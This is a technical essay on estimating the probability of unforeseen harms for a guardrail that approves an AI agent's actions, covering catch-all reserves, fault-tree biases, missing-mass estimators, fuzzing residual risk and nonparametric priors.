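De Heide's remedy still gives a new hypothesis a prior from a limited reserve. But it sets the hypothesis's likelihood for past data to the probability the reasoner gave those data at the time, so only later evidence can raise or lower its share. This restores a version of the guarantee, but it would work badly in the foul-water case. The hose hypothesis would enter at 4% and stay there, and the estimate for the second closure would be 5.6%, low enough for the guardrail to allow the closure.

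Earman's and de Heide's worries are compatible, because a real mechanism that explains the old data moderately well can get too little probability, while an invented one that explains them perfectly gets too much. The hose has independent support, since hoses are known to siphon, so ignoring the old complaint would discard good evidence. Hypotheses from an automated generator that writes thousands of them to match one town's records deserve much more suspicion. A developer could show the generator only part of the records and calculate the likelihoods of its hypotheses on the rest.

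### Records, refills and old approvals

An estimator that follows the hybrid rule must store the likelihoods as well as its latest posteriors. In the foul-water case, likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.1 gave posteriors of 80% and 20%. Likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01 would have given the same posteriors, but the hose hypothesis would have entered at 68% instead of 18%.

Calculating the likelihood of the new hypothesis also requires the raw data. Wenmackers and Romeijn stress that raw data should be sacrosanct, because a new hypothesis can change their interpretation. In their example, a food inspector first records five dishes as infected. When she later suspects that her test strips are unreliable, she can treat only the five positive test results as data. A neural network that outputs only a final probability may keep neither the data nor the likelihoods in a usable form.

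The other rules have different requirements. Under the vocal version, the estimator must carry the unknown terms through every calculation. The silent version needs little storage, but someone must supply the new hypothesis's posterior. De Heide's rule requires a log of the probabilities the estimator gave to each piece of evidence when it arrived. Reverse Bayesianism requires the estimator to keep probabilities for the old states, and someone must decide how much probability to give the new ones.

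None of these rules restores the reserve to 0.1 after part of it goes to the hose hypothesis, leaving 0.06. The engineers could restore it by multiplying the priors of the three explicit hypotheses by 0.9/0.94, which preserves their ratios. But this lowers the probabilities of those hypotheses without any evidence against them in particular. The discovery of the hose might justify the change, as a sign that the engineers' lists tend to be incomplete. But the hose may have been the only hypothesis missing, in which case the smaller reserve is right. The developer should choose a rule for refilling the reserve in advance, because anyone who sets the reserve after seeing a proposed action can pick the value that gives the decision they want.

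The guardrail's earlier approvals also need checking. If it had allowed a closure because it estimated the probability of harm at 1.8%, and it would now estimate 17%, similar approvals may have the same fault. Completed actions can't be undone, but their outcomes are evidence about the new mechanism, and the town may still have time to warn households. Standing permissions, such as one that lets an AI agent close valves every night, are more urgent to check. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a more general form of this problem, in which an AI system commits to a plan and then discovers a consideration that would have changed the plan.

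To find the affected approvals, the engineers need a log that describes each action in more detail than the original estimate required. An entry that reads "valve closed, estimated harm 1.8%" won't help them look for hoses. They would need the date, the location and a list of the premises beyond the valve, and somebody would have had to record these before anyone knew why they mattered.

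## Judging how large the reserve should be

The engineers in the foul-water case kept a reserve of 0.1 for explanations they hadn't thought of, but the rules for revising probabilities gave them no reason to choose 0.1 over 0.01 or 0.5. They could ask people who know the water supply well how likely it is that the true explanation is missing from the list, but psychologists have found that people answering such questions usually reserve too little.

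### A car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people's judgements depend on how the tree is drawn. Their example was a car that fails to start. The full tree had six named branches, for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems.

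One group of students saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches deleted. All the students estimated how many out of every 100 failures to start were caused by each branch they saw, and the estimates had to add up to 100. The researchers warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Anyone who allowed for the deleted causes should therefore have added those causes' share to "all other problems".

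*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later paper, gives the figures and describes a repeat of the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Deleted branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
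| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The full-tree figures come from separate groups of 93 students and 13 mechanics. People assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still on the page. In the first pruned tree, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although participants had no new information about batteries. A second study repeated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

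The last column of the table gives the estimates of other people, who saw the full tree. These figures don't come from repair records, so the experiment shows that people's estimates are inconsistent, but not how far they are from the truth. The full tree may have had gaps too, in which case even 46.8% was too low.

Multiplying every reserve by two or three won't reliably correct for the bias. The three groups should have given between 2.1 and 3.3 times as much as they did, but those factors depend on how much the researchers deleted. Engineers don't know how much is missing from their own list, and if it is complete, any increase makes the reserve worse.

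The remedy also depends on why people make the mistake. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. If people can't easily think of the missing causes, having them write down more causes first should help. If they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, telling them how that person made the list might help more.

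### Support for what people have named

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

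$$P(A,B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

where $s$ is the support. *Unpacking* a description means naming the possibilities it includes. As Brenner and Koehler explain, this gives the description more support, even though it still covers the same event.

The fault-tree figures give a rough idea of how strong this effect can be, if we treat the shares on the full tree as measures of support and assume that the branches still named on the pruned tree kept theirs. The starting, ignition and mischief branches had a combined support of 39.0 when students saw them named. When those branches were missing, students gave 14.0% to "other", which implies that the missing branches added only about 0.9 to the support for "other". For the mechanics, the same branches had a support of 38.1 when named and added about 9.3 to "other" when deleted.

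Slovic and colleagues said the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a bit harsh by this measure, although the groups were small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust enough.

Unpacking the reserve is an obvious remedy, but unpacking can push the number in either direction. Suppose the engineers' listed theories have a support of 9 and "something else" has a support of 1, so they reserve 10%. If a colleague asks instead about "a garden hose, a private well, a contractor's mistake or something else", the support might rise to 3 and the reserve to 25%. Someone who wanted a smaller reserve could unpack the listed theories instead, by naming every seal that might have worn. The developer should settle the wording of the question before seeing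 the proposed action, and it would be sensible to try more than one wording to see how much the answer changes.

Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking has a weaker effect when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking for frequencies may help, but it isn't a complete solution, because the students in the fault-tree study were already estimating failures out of 100.

### Thirteen stances on consciousness

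A recent attempt to estimate whether AI systems are conscious faces the same problem, with theories instead of car parts. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) present a model developed mainly at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. By consciousness they mean subjective experience. Experts disagree about what it requires, so the model includes thirteen *stances*, ranging from detailed scientific theories to informal views, such as the view that a system is conscious if it seems like a person when you interact with it.

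For each of thirteen stances, a separate Bayesian model estimates the probability that a system is conscious, using evidence from a pool of 206 indicators. The researchers then average the results, giving more weight to the stances that experts in a small pilot study found more plausible. They acknowledge that the list of stances is incomplete, say they want to add more, and urge particular caution in interpreting the probabilities. But the average gives no weight to stances missing from the list.

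An unknown stance would have the same problem as any catch-all. In this model, a stance specifies which features of a system matter for consciousness and how much. Without a stated theory, someone would have to choose the probability of consciousness by hand.

Leaving the unknown stance out still has consequences, however. If $a$ is the average over the listed stances and $r$ is a reserve for an unlisted one, then

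$$(1-r)\,a + r\,a = a$$

Omitting the reserve gives the same answer as including it and assuming that the unknown theory agrees with the average of the known ones. If the known theories gave an average probability of 20% that some system is conscious, a 10% reserve without that assumption would put the probability anywhere between 18% and 28%.

Comparisons between systems may depend less on the size of the reserve. Shiller and colleagues found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, though not decisively, and strongly favoured consciousness in chickens. If an unknown theory gave both the same probability of being conscious, adding a reserve would move the two estimates closer together but wouldn't change their order. The order might change if the theory treated computers and living brains very differently.

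The expert weights are ratings of the relative plausibility of thirteen listed stances, so they can't show how much credence the experts would have kept for a fourteenth. A future survey could ask for that number directly, but the students' answers about cars in the fault-tree study suggest that it would be too low.

### Deleting a known cause from the list

A developer could use past valve closures to test the estimator as well as the hypothesis generator, in a version of the fault-tree experiment. The developer would delete the true explanation from the list in half of the cases and ask the estimator how probable it is that the list is missing something. If the estimator is a language model, this could be a multiple-choice test in which the right answer is sometimes absent and the last option is always "none of the above".

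The other half of the cases should have complete lists, because a model that always answered "none of the above" would get a perfect score on the incomplete ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives this answer for 60% of incomplete lists and 20% of complete ones. If 1% of lists in ordinary use are incomplete, an answer of "none of the above" raises the probability that a list is incomplete from 1% to only about 3%. Any other answer lowers it to about 0.5%.

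The test can therefore show how seriously to take the model's warnings, but the developer still needs to get the 1% from somewhere else. The test is also easier than the real task in one respect, because a model that already knows the right answer may notice that it is missing from the list. The model doesn't already know an unconceived mechanism, so it has to infer the gap from how poorly everything on the list fits the evidence. It can't do this when the listed explanations all fit, as they did for the winter closures.

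Besides keeping the cases out of the model's training data, the developer could make the test harder by choosing cases in which a false explanation fits the records well. A model that did well only when the false explanations were absurd would deserve little trust in a case like the hose.

### What a failed search is worth

The engineers could also search for missing mechanisms and lower their reserve if they find none. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) examine when this kind of reasoning works. They were interested in theories that experiments can't yet test, such as string theory. Supporters sometimes trust such a theory partly because scientists have looked hard for alternatives and failed to find any.

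A failed search doesn't follow from the theory itself, so Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of alternatives that exist. If there are few, a search is more likely to fail. It is also more likely that the theory scientists did find is *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. They prove that a failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate under these conditions:

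1. Once we know how many alternatives there are, learning that the search failed doesn't change the probability that the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives. Difficulty here includes the scientists' abilities and resources.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory is adequate.
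5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that might be the true one, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory strictly more likely, at some level of difficulty.

Let $T$ be the claim that the theory is adequate and $F$ the failure of the search. Write $y_i$ for the probability that there are $i$ alternatives and $d_j$ for the probability that the difficulty is at level $j$. Then $t_i$ is the probability of an adequate theory given $i$ alternatives, and $f_{ij}$ is the probability of a failed search given $i$ alternatives and difficulty $j$. The proof rests on this equation:

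$$P(T,F) - P(T)P(F) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{i \ne k} d_j\, y_i\, y_k\,(t_i - t_k)(f_{ij} - f_{kj})$$

For any two numbers $i$ and $k$, the differences in brackets never have opposite signs, because having fewer alternatives makes it more likely both that the theory is adequate and that the search fails. So no term can be negative, and the fifth condition makes at least one positive. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain.

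The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. For a reserve, we can simplify the problem to two possibilities, that the list is complete or that it lacks at least one mechanism. Let $r_0$ be the reserve before the search and $s$ the probability that the search would find something if anything were missing. After a search that finds nothing, the reserve is

$$r = \frac{r_0(1-s)}{1 - r_0 s}$$

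If a search for missing alternatives finds none, a reserve of 20% would fall to 2.4% if the search had a 90% chance of finding one that existed. It would fall to 11% if that chance was 50%, and to 18% if it was 10%. If the search couldn't have found anything, the reserve would stay at 20%.

The engineers may not know how good their search is. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support it more strongly than it supports the theory. Suppose the engineers think their search is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of finding a missing mechanism if there is one, or weak, with a 10% chance. One failed search lowers the reserve to 11%, the same as if they knew the chance was 50%. But it also raises the probability that the search is weak from 50% to 54%.

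Uncertainty about the chance of success matters much more when the engineers repeat the search. If each of ten independent searches had a known 50% chance of success, ten failures would lower the reserve to 0.02%. If all ten had the same unknown chance, either 90% or 10%, the reserve would fall only to 4.2%, because ten weak searches could easily miss the same thing.

The second condition is doubtful for harm estimation. A complicated plant probably has more unlisted mechanisms than a simple one, and they are probably harder to find. Suppose a simple plant has a 10% chance of having an unlisted mechanism, and a search would find it 90% of the time. For a complicated plant, the figures are 60% and 10%. Engineers who think their plant is equally likely to be either kind start with a reserve of 35%, and a failed search lowers it only to 30%. If the search had the same 50% chance of finding an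 unlisted mechanism in either kind of plant, the reserve would have fallen to 21%.

The search also depends on what the engineers count as an alternative. Dawid and colleagues count two theories as the same if they make the same predictions or differ only in details such as the value of a parameter. They note that particle physicists were confident that there was no alternative to the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, but not very confident in any particular model of it. The engineers might similarly rule out every kind of backflow from private premises without listing every hose. Grouping mechanisms this way makes the search more manageable, but mechanisms of the same kind can differ greatly in how much harm they do.

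All of these calculations need an initial reserve. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at similar theories in the same research programme. If those theories have repeatedly made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and their record can guide the estimate for the new theory. Stanford drew the opposite lesson from the history of biology, so the estimate depends heavily on which theories count as similar. Dawid and colleagues describe their suggestion as informal and at best a partial justification.

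### When the argument itself may be flawed

A developer might try to avoid the problem by offering an argument that the harm is extremely improbable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument really gives the probability of the harm if the argument is sound. The underlying theory might be wrong, the model might misrepresent the problem, or someone might have made a mistake in the calculation. With $X$ for the harmful event and $A$ for the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

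$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

This has the same form as the valve estimate with a reserve, except that the chance of a flawed argument also covers calculation errors.

Suppose the argument gives a probability of 1 in $10^9$. There is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the event has a 0.1% chance of happening. The total is then

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6}$$

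The event is about a thousand times as probable as the argument's estimate, and the possibility of a flaw in the argument accounts for 99.9% of the total probability. Even if the estimate had been 1 in $10^{12}$, the total would still be about one in a million.

Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, although physicists hadn't published a figure. It also quotes another physicist, Lisa Randall, who wrote in a different context that a prediction of low risk is "meaningless" if the uncertainties in its assumptions are much greater. This is too strong as a general rule. The argument in the example above couldn't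 justify a figure as low as one in a billion, but it was still very useful because it lowered the estimated risk from one in a thousand to one in a million.

Very small probabilities often come from multiplying larger ones. If a plant has five safety systems and each has a 1 in 63 chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in $10^9$, provided the failures are independent. They weren't independent at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where, according to Slovic and colleagues, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

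A second argument can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one, but only if the two don't share a weakness. If two arguments each have an independent 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of the event would fall to about 2 in $10^9$. But if both arguments rest on an assumption that has a 0.01% chance of being false, that chance adds about 1 in $10^7$ to the probability of the event.

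The 0.1% chance of a flaw may be too low. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. After a lecture on probability and calibration, another group was right 96% of the time at those odds.

These were quick answers by people with no special expertise, so they are weak evidence about a careful safety analysis. But Slovic and colleagues also cite a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of including the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of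 this would have been 1 in 128.

Estimating the probability of harm if the argument is flawed is just as difficult, but past failures of similar systems can help. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. Suppose an engineering argument gives a particular dam a failure probability of 1 in $10^9$, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed. If we use 1 in 300 as the failure probability when the argument is flawed, the dam's overall failure probability is about 1 in 30,000.

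Even this may be too low, because a mistake that invalidates the argument for a dam's safety can also make the dam itself less safe. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam on engineers who were certain they had solved the serious problems that arose during construction. A dam whose engineers have made such a mistake is probably more likely to fail than the average new dam.

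## Estimating unseen harms from counts of past incidents

The engineers can lower a reserve by searching for missing mechanisms, but they need an initial figure, and a log of past incidents is one source for it. If many kinds of incident in the log have happened only once, the next incident may well be of a kind that hasn't happened at all. Statisticians call the total probability of kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample the *missing mass*, and there is a simple way to estimate it.

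### Counting the kinds that have occurred once

The standard formula comes from Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*. If a sample contains $N$ cases, and $n_1$ kinds have occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next case is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Good wrote mainly about animal species, but he also mentioned accident proneness as an application. He gave Alan Turing much of the credit for the method, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimator. McAllester and Schapire (2000), in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, explain that Turing developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma code. Operators picked part of each key by opening a book of three-letter sequences, and they tended to land on the same entries, such as one at the top of a page where the binding had creased. Turing wanted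 to know how likely he was to have already recorded the current entry.

Suppose a water company has logged 1,000 incidents and its engineers have sorted them into 60 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The formula doesn't use the total number of kinds. If all 60 kinds had occurred at least twice, the estimate would have been zero.

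The kinds of incident that appear only once in the log help estimate how often the next incident will be of a new kind. An incident in the log would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if it was the only one of its kind. That is true of twelve incidents. If the next incident comes from the same process as the others, the chance that it will be of a new kind should be about 12 in 1,000.

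Strictly, this argument gives the missing mass for a log of 999 incidents. Writing $p_k$ for the probability of kind $k$, and assuming the incidents are independent, the two averages to compare are

$$\frac{E[n_1]}{N} = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N}$$

The terms differ only by a factor of $1-p_k$, which is close to one for any kind of incident rare enough to be missing from the log. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) notes that the estimate is too high on average by at most $1/N$, which is 0.1 percentage points for this log.

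The 1.2% is a share of incidents, but a guardrail needs a probability for a proposed action. If the 1,000 incidents came from 50,000 actions, the chance that the next action causes an incident of a new kind is about 12/50,000, or 0.024%. Unlike the reserves in earlier sections, this figure is already a probability of harm, so the engineers don't have to guess how harmful an unlisted possibility would be. But it is an average over all actions, so it is the same for closing a main valve as for reading a meter.

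### How far off the estimate could be

McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit on the missing mass $M_0$ that applies whatever the probabilities of the different kinds. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of sample,

$$M_0 \le \frac{n_1}{N} + (2\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}$$

For 1,000 incidents and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.29. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a new kind of incident is below about 30%, which is 25 times their estimate. They would need about 850,000 incidents to reduce the margin to one percentage point. Another theorem in the same paper limits the error in both directions, but its margin for this log is greater than one, so it doesn't exclude any probability.

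Much of the looseness comes from the method of proof. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a later result, which bounds the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average by more than $\varepsilon$ at $e^{-\varepsilon^2 N}$. Combining this bound with McAllester and Schapire's limit on how far $n_1/N$ can fall below its average roughly halves the margin, to 15 percentage points.

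The typical error is much smaller than either margin. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimator's worst-case mean squared error is between $0.608/N$ and $0.617/N$, which for 1,000 incidents means an error of about 2.5 percentage points. It also shows that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below $1/(4N)$, or 1.6 points for the same number of incidents. The error for the engineers' log may be smaller than in the worst case, but the engineers shouldn't put much weight on the difference between 1.2% and, say, 2%.

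### When to stop testing software

Software testing is a good place to check the estimator, because testers can keep generating cases and count how many are new. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find any that make the program fail. If the fuzzer has found no bugs so far, the *residual risk* is the probability that the next input will trigger one.

Marcel Böhme, in *STADS* (2018), proposed treating the parts of a program as species, which an input discovers by running them for the first time. Testers who have found no bugs can't estimate the residual risk from bugs, so they estimate the chance of discovering a new species instead. This chance is an upper limit on the residual risk as long as a new bug counts as a discovery. In practice testers count pieces of code, so a new bug in code that earlier inputs have run would not count.

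In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested the estimator on eight widely used programs. They ran the fuzzer 20 times on each and compared the estimates made over 24 hours with what the fuzzer later discovered. The Good–Turing estimates were usually too high, because a single input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once and the formula counts each piece separately. In one run on Freetype2, the fuzzer had reached 425 pieces of code exactly once after 24 hours, but these fell into only 59 groups of pieces reached together. When the fuzzer generated as many inputs again, 58 of the new inputs reached something new.

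Lee and Böhme's estimator therefore counts the inputs that reached at least one piece of code reached only once, rather than the pieces themselves. The table shows how many minutes, on average, testers would have continued if they had planned to stop once the chance of a discovery fell below a threshold.

| Program | Threshold | When the chance fell below it | Good–Turing | Lee and Böhme's estimator |
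|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| Freetype2 | 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 | 354.6 | 92.2 |
| Libjpeg | 1 in 1 million | 469.4 | 1,064.5 | 571.7 |
| Libpng | 1 in 10 million | 291.7 | 565.1 | 539.3 |
| Libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

The new estimator was much better on the first three programs, slightly better on Libpng, and poor on Libpcap, where the fuzzer rarely discovered anything. Neither estimator came close to the actual risk of a bug, since most new code is harmless. In four programs where the fuzzer found bugs, the average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the true risk for the Good–Turing estimate, and between 38 and 348 times for the new estimator. Overestimating risk is the more cautious error, but a guardrail that overestimated harm a thousandfold would block nearly everything.

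An incident log can have the same fault. If one burst main floods a cellar, closes a school and causes a pump to fail, and none of these has happened before, the engineers might log three new kinds of incident when they should count the burst main once.

### Testing whether a particular case is new

The 1.2% applies to the next incident before anyone has looked at it. Once an incident has begun, its details may show whether it resembles earlier ones. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for this based on *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that output a set of possible answers and guarantee how often the set will include the right one.

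The test produces a p-value for the claim that the case is of a new kind, and a low value counts against that claim. Without any details of the case, the p-value is $(n_1+1)/(N+1)$, which is 13/1,001, or 1.3%, for the water company. With details, it can fall as low as 1/1,001 if the case looks more ordinary than all twelve of the once-only incidents. The system outputs a set of familiar kinds and adds a "joker", which stands for every kind not yet in the data, unless the p-value is low enough.

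Standard conformal methods can fail badly because they leave out the joker. Xie and colleagues give the example of a system with 100 labelled cases, where the next case has a 50% chance of having a new label. A standard method designed to include the right answer 90% of the time would include it at most 50% of the time. They also tested both approaches on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, aiming to include the right person 80% of the time. The version with the joker met the target at every sample size they tried, from 2,000 to 6,000 photographs, while the standard version fell short with few photographs.

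However, the guarantee is too weak for a guardrail. It limits only how often a case is both new and ruled out as new by the system. If the engineers set the limit at 5%, the system will never use the joker for their log, because the p-value can't exceed 1.3%. The system will then miss every incident of a new kind, but the guarantee will still hold because such incidents are rare. A limit of 0.5% would be more useful, but if incidents of new kinds make up 1.2% of the total, the system could still miss about two fifths of them.

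### When future incidents come from a different process

The leave-one-out argument depends on the next incident being interchangeable with those in the log. The engineers can partly check this from the dates of the twelve once-only incidents. If the process hasn't changed, these should be spread evenly through the log, with two or three among the latest 200 incidents. Suppose nine of them are among the latest 200, and the company handed control of its valves to an AI agent just before those 200 began. The chance of such a cluster in a stable process is less than 1 in 10,000. The engineers should then apply the leave-one-out argument to the recent incidents only. Nine of those 200 would have been new to the rest of the log, so the estimate becomes 4.5%.

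This check can only detect changes that have already happened. If the company replaces its agent with a more capable one tomorrow, the new agent may take actions that the old one never could, and the log contains nothing about them. Fuzzing shows how large the resulting error can be. Many fuzzers learn by keeping the inputs that reached new code and modifying them further. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer does, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Testers who trusted the estimate might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk they thought they had reached. The paper proposes estimators that allow for this, and Lee and Böhme have since improved one of them, but these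 rely on a record of how the fuzzer changed its inputs. An engineer is unlikely to have a comparable record for an AI agent that has learned to plan better.

Unseen harms are even harder to estimate when an adversary causes them. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using Good–Turing in security assessments, but only to estimate what an attacker would find with similar or fewer resources and a no more efficient fuzzer. Someone who has studied the company's defences would choose a method that isn't in the log. The chance that their attack is of a new kind could then be close to 100%, even if no kind in the log had occurred only once.

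The guardrail also changes which incidents occur. Suppose it learns from the log and prevents 90% of incidents of familiar kinds, but none of the new kinds. Of every 1,000 incidents that would have happened without it, 988 are of familiar kinds and 12 are of new kinds. About 99 of the familiar ones still occur, along with all 12 new ones, so new kinds now make up 11% of incidents instead of 1.2%. Their rate per action hasn't changed, so the per-action estimate is still right, but 1.2% is now too low by a factor of nine as a share of incidents.

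### How finely to divide the log

The engineers defined the 60 kinds themselves. If they had recorded only "contaminated water" and "loss of supply", both would occur many times and the estimate would be zero. If they had sorted incidents by street, cause and time of day, 400 of the 1,000 might be unique, and the estimate would be 40%. Merging kinds can never raise the estimate, so an engineer who wanted a low figure could always get one by using broader categories.

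One response is to replace the categories with a measure of distance between incidents. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimator this way, with a radius that determines how close two incidents must be to count as the same. The engineers could then calculate the estimate for several radii to see how quickly it changes, but they would still need a reason to prefer one radius.

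For a guardrail, two incidents should probably count as the same kind if an estimator that had learned from the first would have given a reasonable warning of the second. By this test, backflow from garden hoses on two adjacent streets is the same kind of incident, but backflow from a hospital's dialysis unit may be a different kind. The developer should fix the categories before calculating the estimate.

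### Harms too rare to appear

A kind of harm that accounts for 1 in 100,000 incidents would be absent from 99% of logs with 1,000 entries. To have a 95% chance of appearing in such a log, it would have to account for about 0.3% of incidents. The estimator does respond to rare kinds when there are enough of them. A thousand kinds that each account for 1 in 100,000 incidents would together make up 1% of incidents and add about ten once-only entries to the log.

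An error of 1 in 100,000 hardly matters if all incidents are equally bad. But if a kind of incident with that probability were a million times as damaging as an ordinary one, it would account for about 90% of the expected damage. The engineers would then need an estimate with a small relative error. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator's ratio to the true missing mass reliably approaches one as the sample grows. Recording more incidents would improve estimates of the common unseen harms before it improved estimates of the catastrophic ones. Some catastrophes would also go unrecorded because they would destroy the company keeping the log.

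### New kinds of event and new explanations

The missing mass differs from the reserve for the catch-all because it concerns events that haven't occurred, while the reserve concerns explanations that nobody has listed. Either can be large when the other is small. The hose in the pesticide tank contaminates the water, which is a familiar kind of incident, by an unlisted mechanism. A cracked main that floods a museum for the first time causes a new kind of incident, even though the engineers had already listed the crack.

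The engineers could estimate the reserve more accurately by sorting the log by cause. Suppose investigators traced the 1,000 incidents to 70 causes, 25 of which had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will have a cause not in the log is then 2.5%. The reserve should be lower than that if the explicit hypotheses already include some of the causes missing from the log.

But this count is accurate only if investigators identify causes correctly. Like the mechanics with the pruned fault tree, they may attribute too much to the causes already on their list. If they record contamination from a hose as a worn seal, the log will have one fewer once-only cause, and the estimate will be too low.

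## Nonparametric priors that keep probability for new explanations

By counting once-only incidents, the engineers can estimate how often something new will happen, but not how probable tonight's pressure readings would be if a new mechanism were at work. A *nonparametric prior* can supply both estimates. It treats the data as a mixture of components, such as kinds of incident or causes of contamination, without fixing the number of components in advance. Each new case either belongs to an existing component or starts a new one.

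### The Chinese restaurant process

The standard example of such a prior is the *Dirichlet process*, and the easiest way to understand it is to imagine a Chinese restaurant. Customers arrive one at a time. Each joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or sits down at an empty one. The customers are cases and the tables are components. If $n$ cases have arrived and $n_k$ of them belong to component $k$, then

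$$P(\text{component } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{new component}) = \frac{\theta}{n+\theta}$$

where $\theta$, the *concentration*, is a positive number that the engineers choose or estimate. With $\theta = 1$, the company's log of 1,000 incidents gives a probability of 1/1,001, or 0.1%, that the next one will be of a new kind.

Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces this rule to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1838 proposed adding one extra category for species not yet observed. Since people can't assign probabilities to outcomes they can't name, Zabell assigns them to patterns of which outcomes are the same. Before the first incident, the engineers can't give a probability to backflow from a dialysis unit if they have never thought of it, but they can give one to the pattern in which the first and third incidents are of one kind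 and the second is of another. With $\theta = 1$ this is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The pattern in which the first two match and the third differs has the same probability, because the order of the cases doesn't matter under this prior.

A new kind of incident therefore fits into the calculation without a special rule for awareness growth. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) reports that De Morgan's model and its best-known successors satisfy reverse Bayesianism, the rule that preserves the ratios between old probabilities. In the restaurant, a customer who sits at a new table adds one to the denominator of every old table's probability, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same.

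### Fitting the prior to the incident log

With $\theta = 1$, the engineers would have expected only seven or eight kinds of incident among the first 1,000, but they recorded 60. Setting $\theta$ to about 14 raises the expected number to 60 and also maximizes the probability of the log. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is then 1.4%.

The *Pitman–Yor process* adds a second parameter, the *discount* $d$, which lies between zero and one. Each existing component gives up $d$ of its count, and the total goes to new components. With $K$ components so far,

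$$P(\text{component } k) = \frac{n_k-d}{n+\theta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{new component}) = \frac{\theta+dK}{n+\theta}$$

For the log, $\theta = 1$ and $d = 0.2$ give 13/1,001, or 1.3%.

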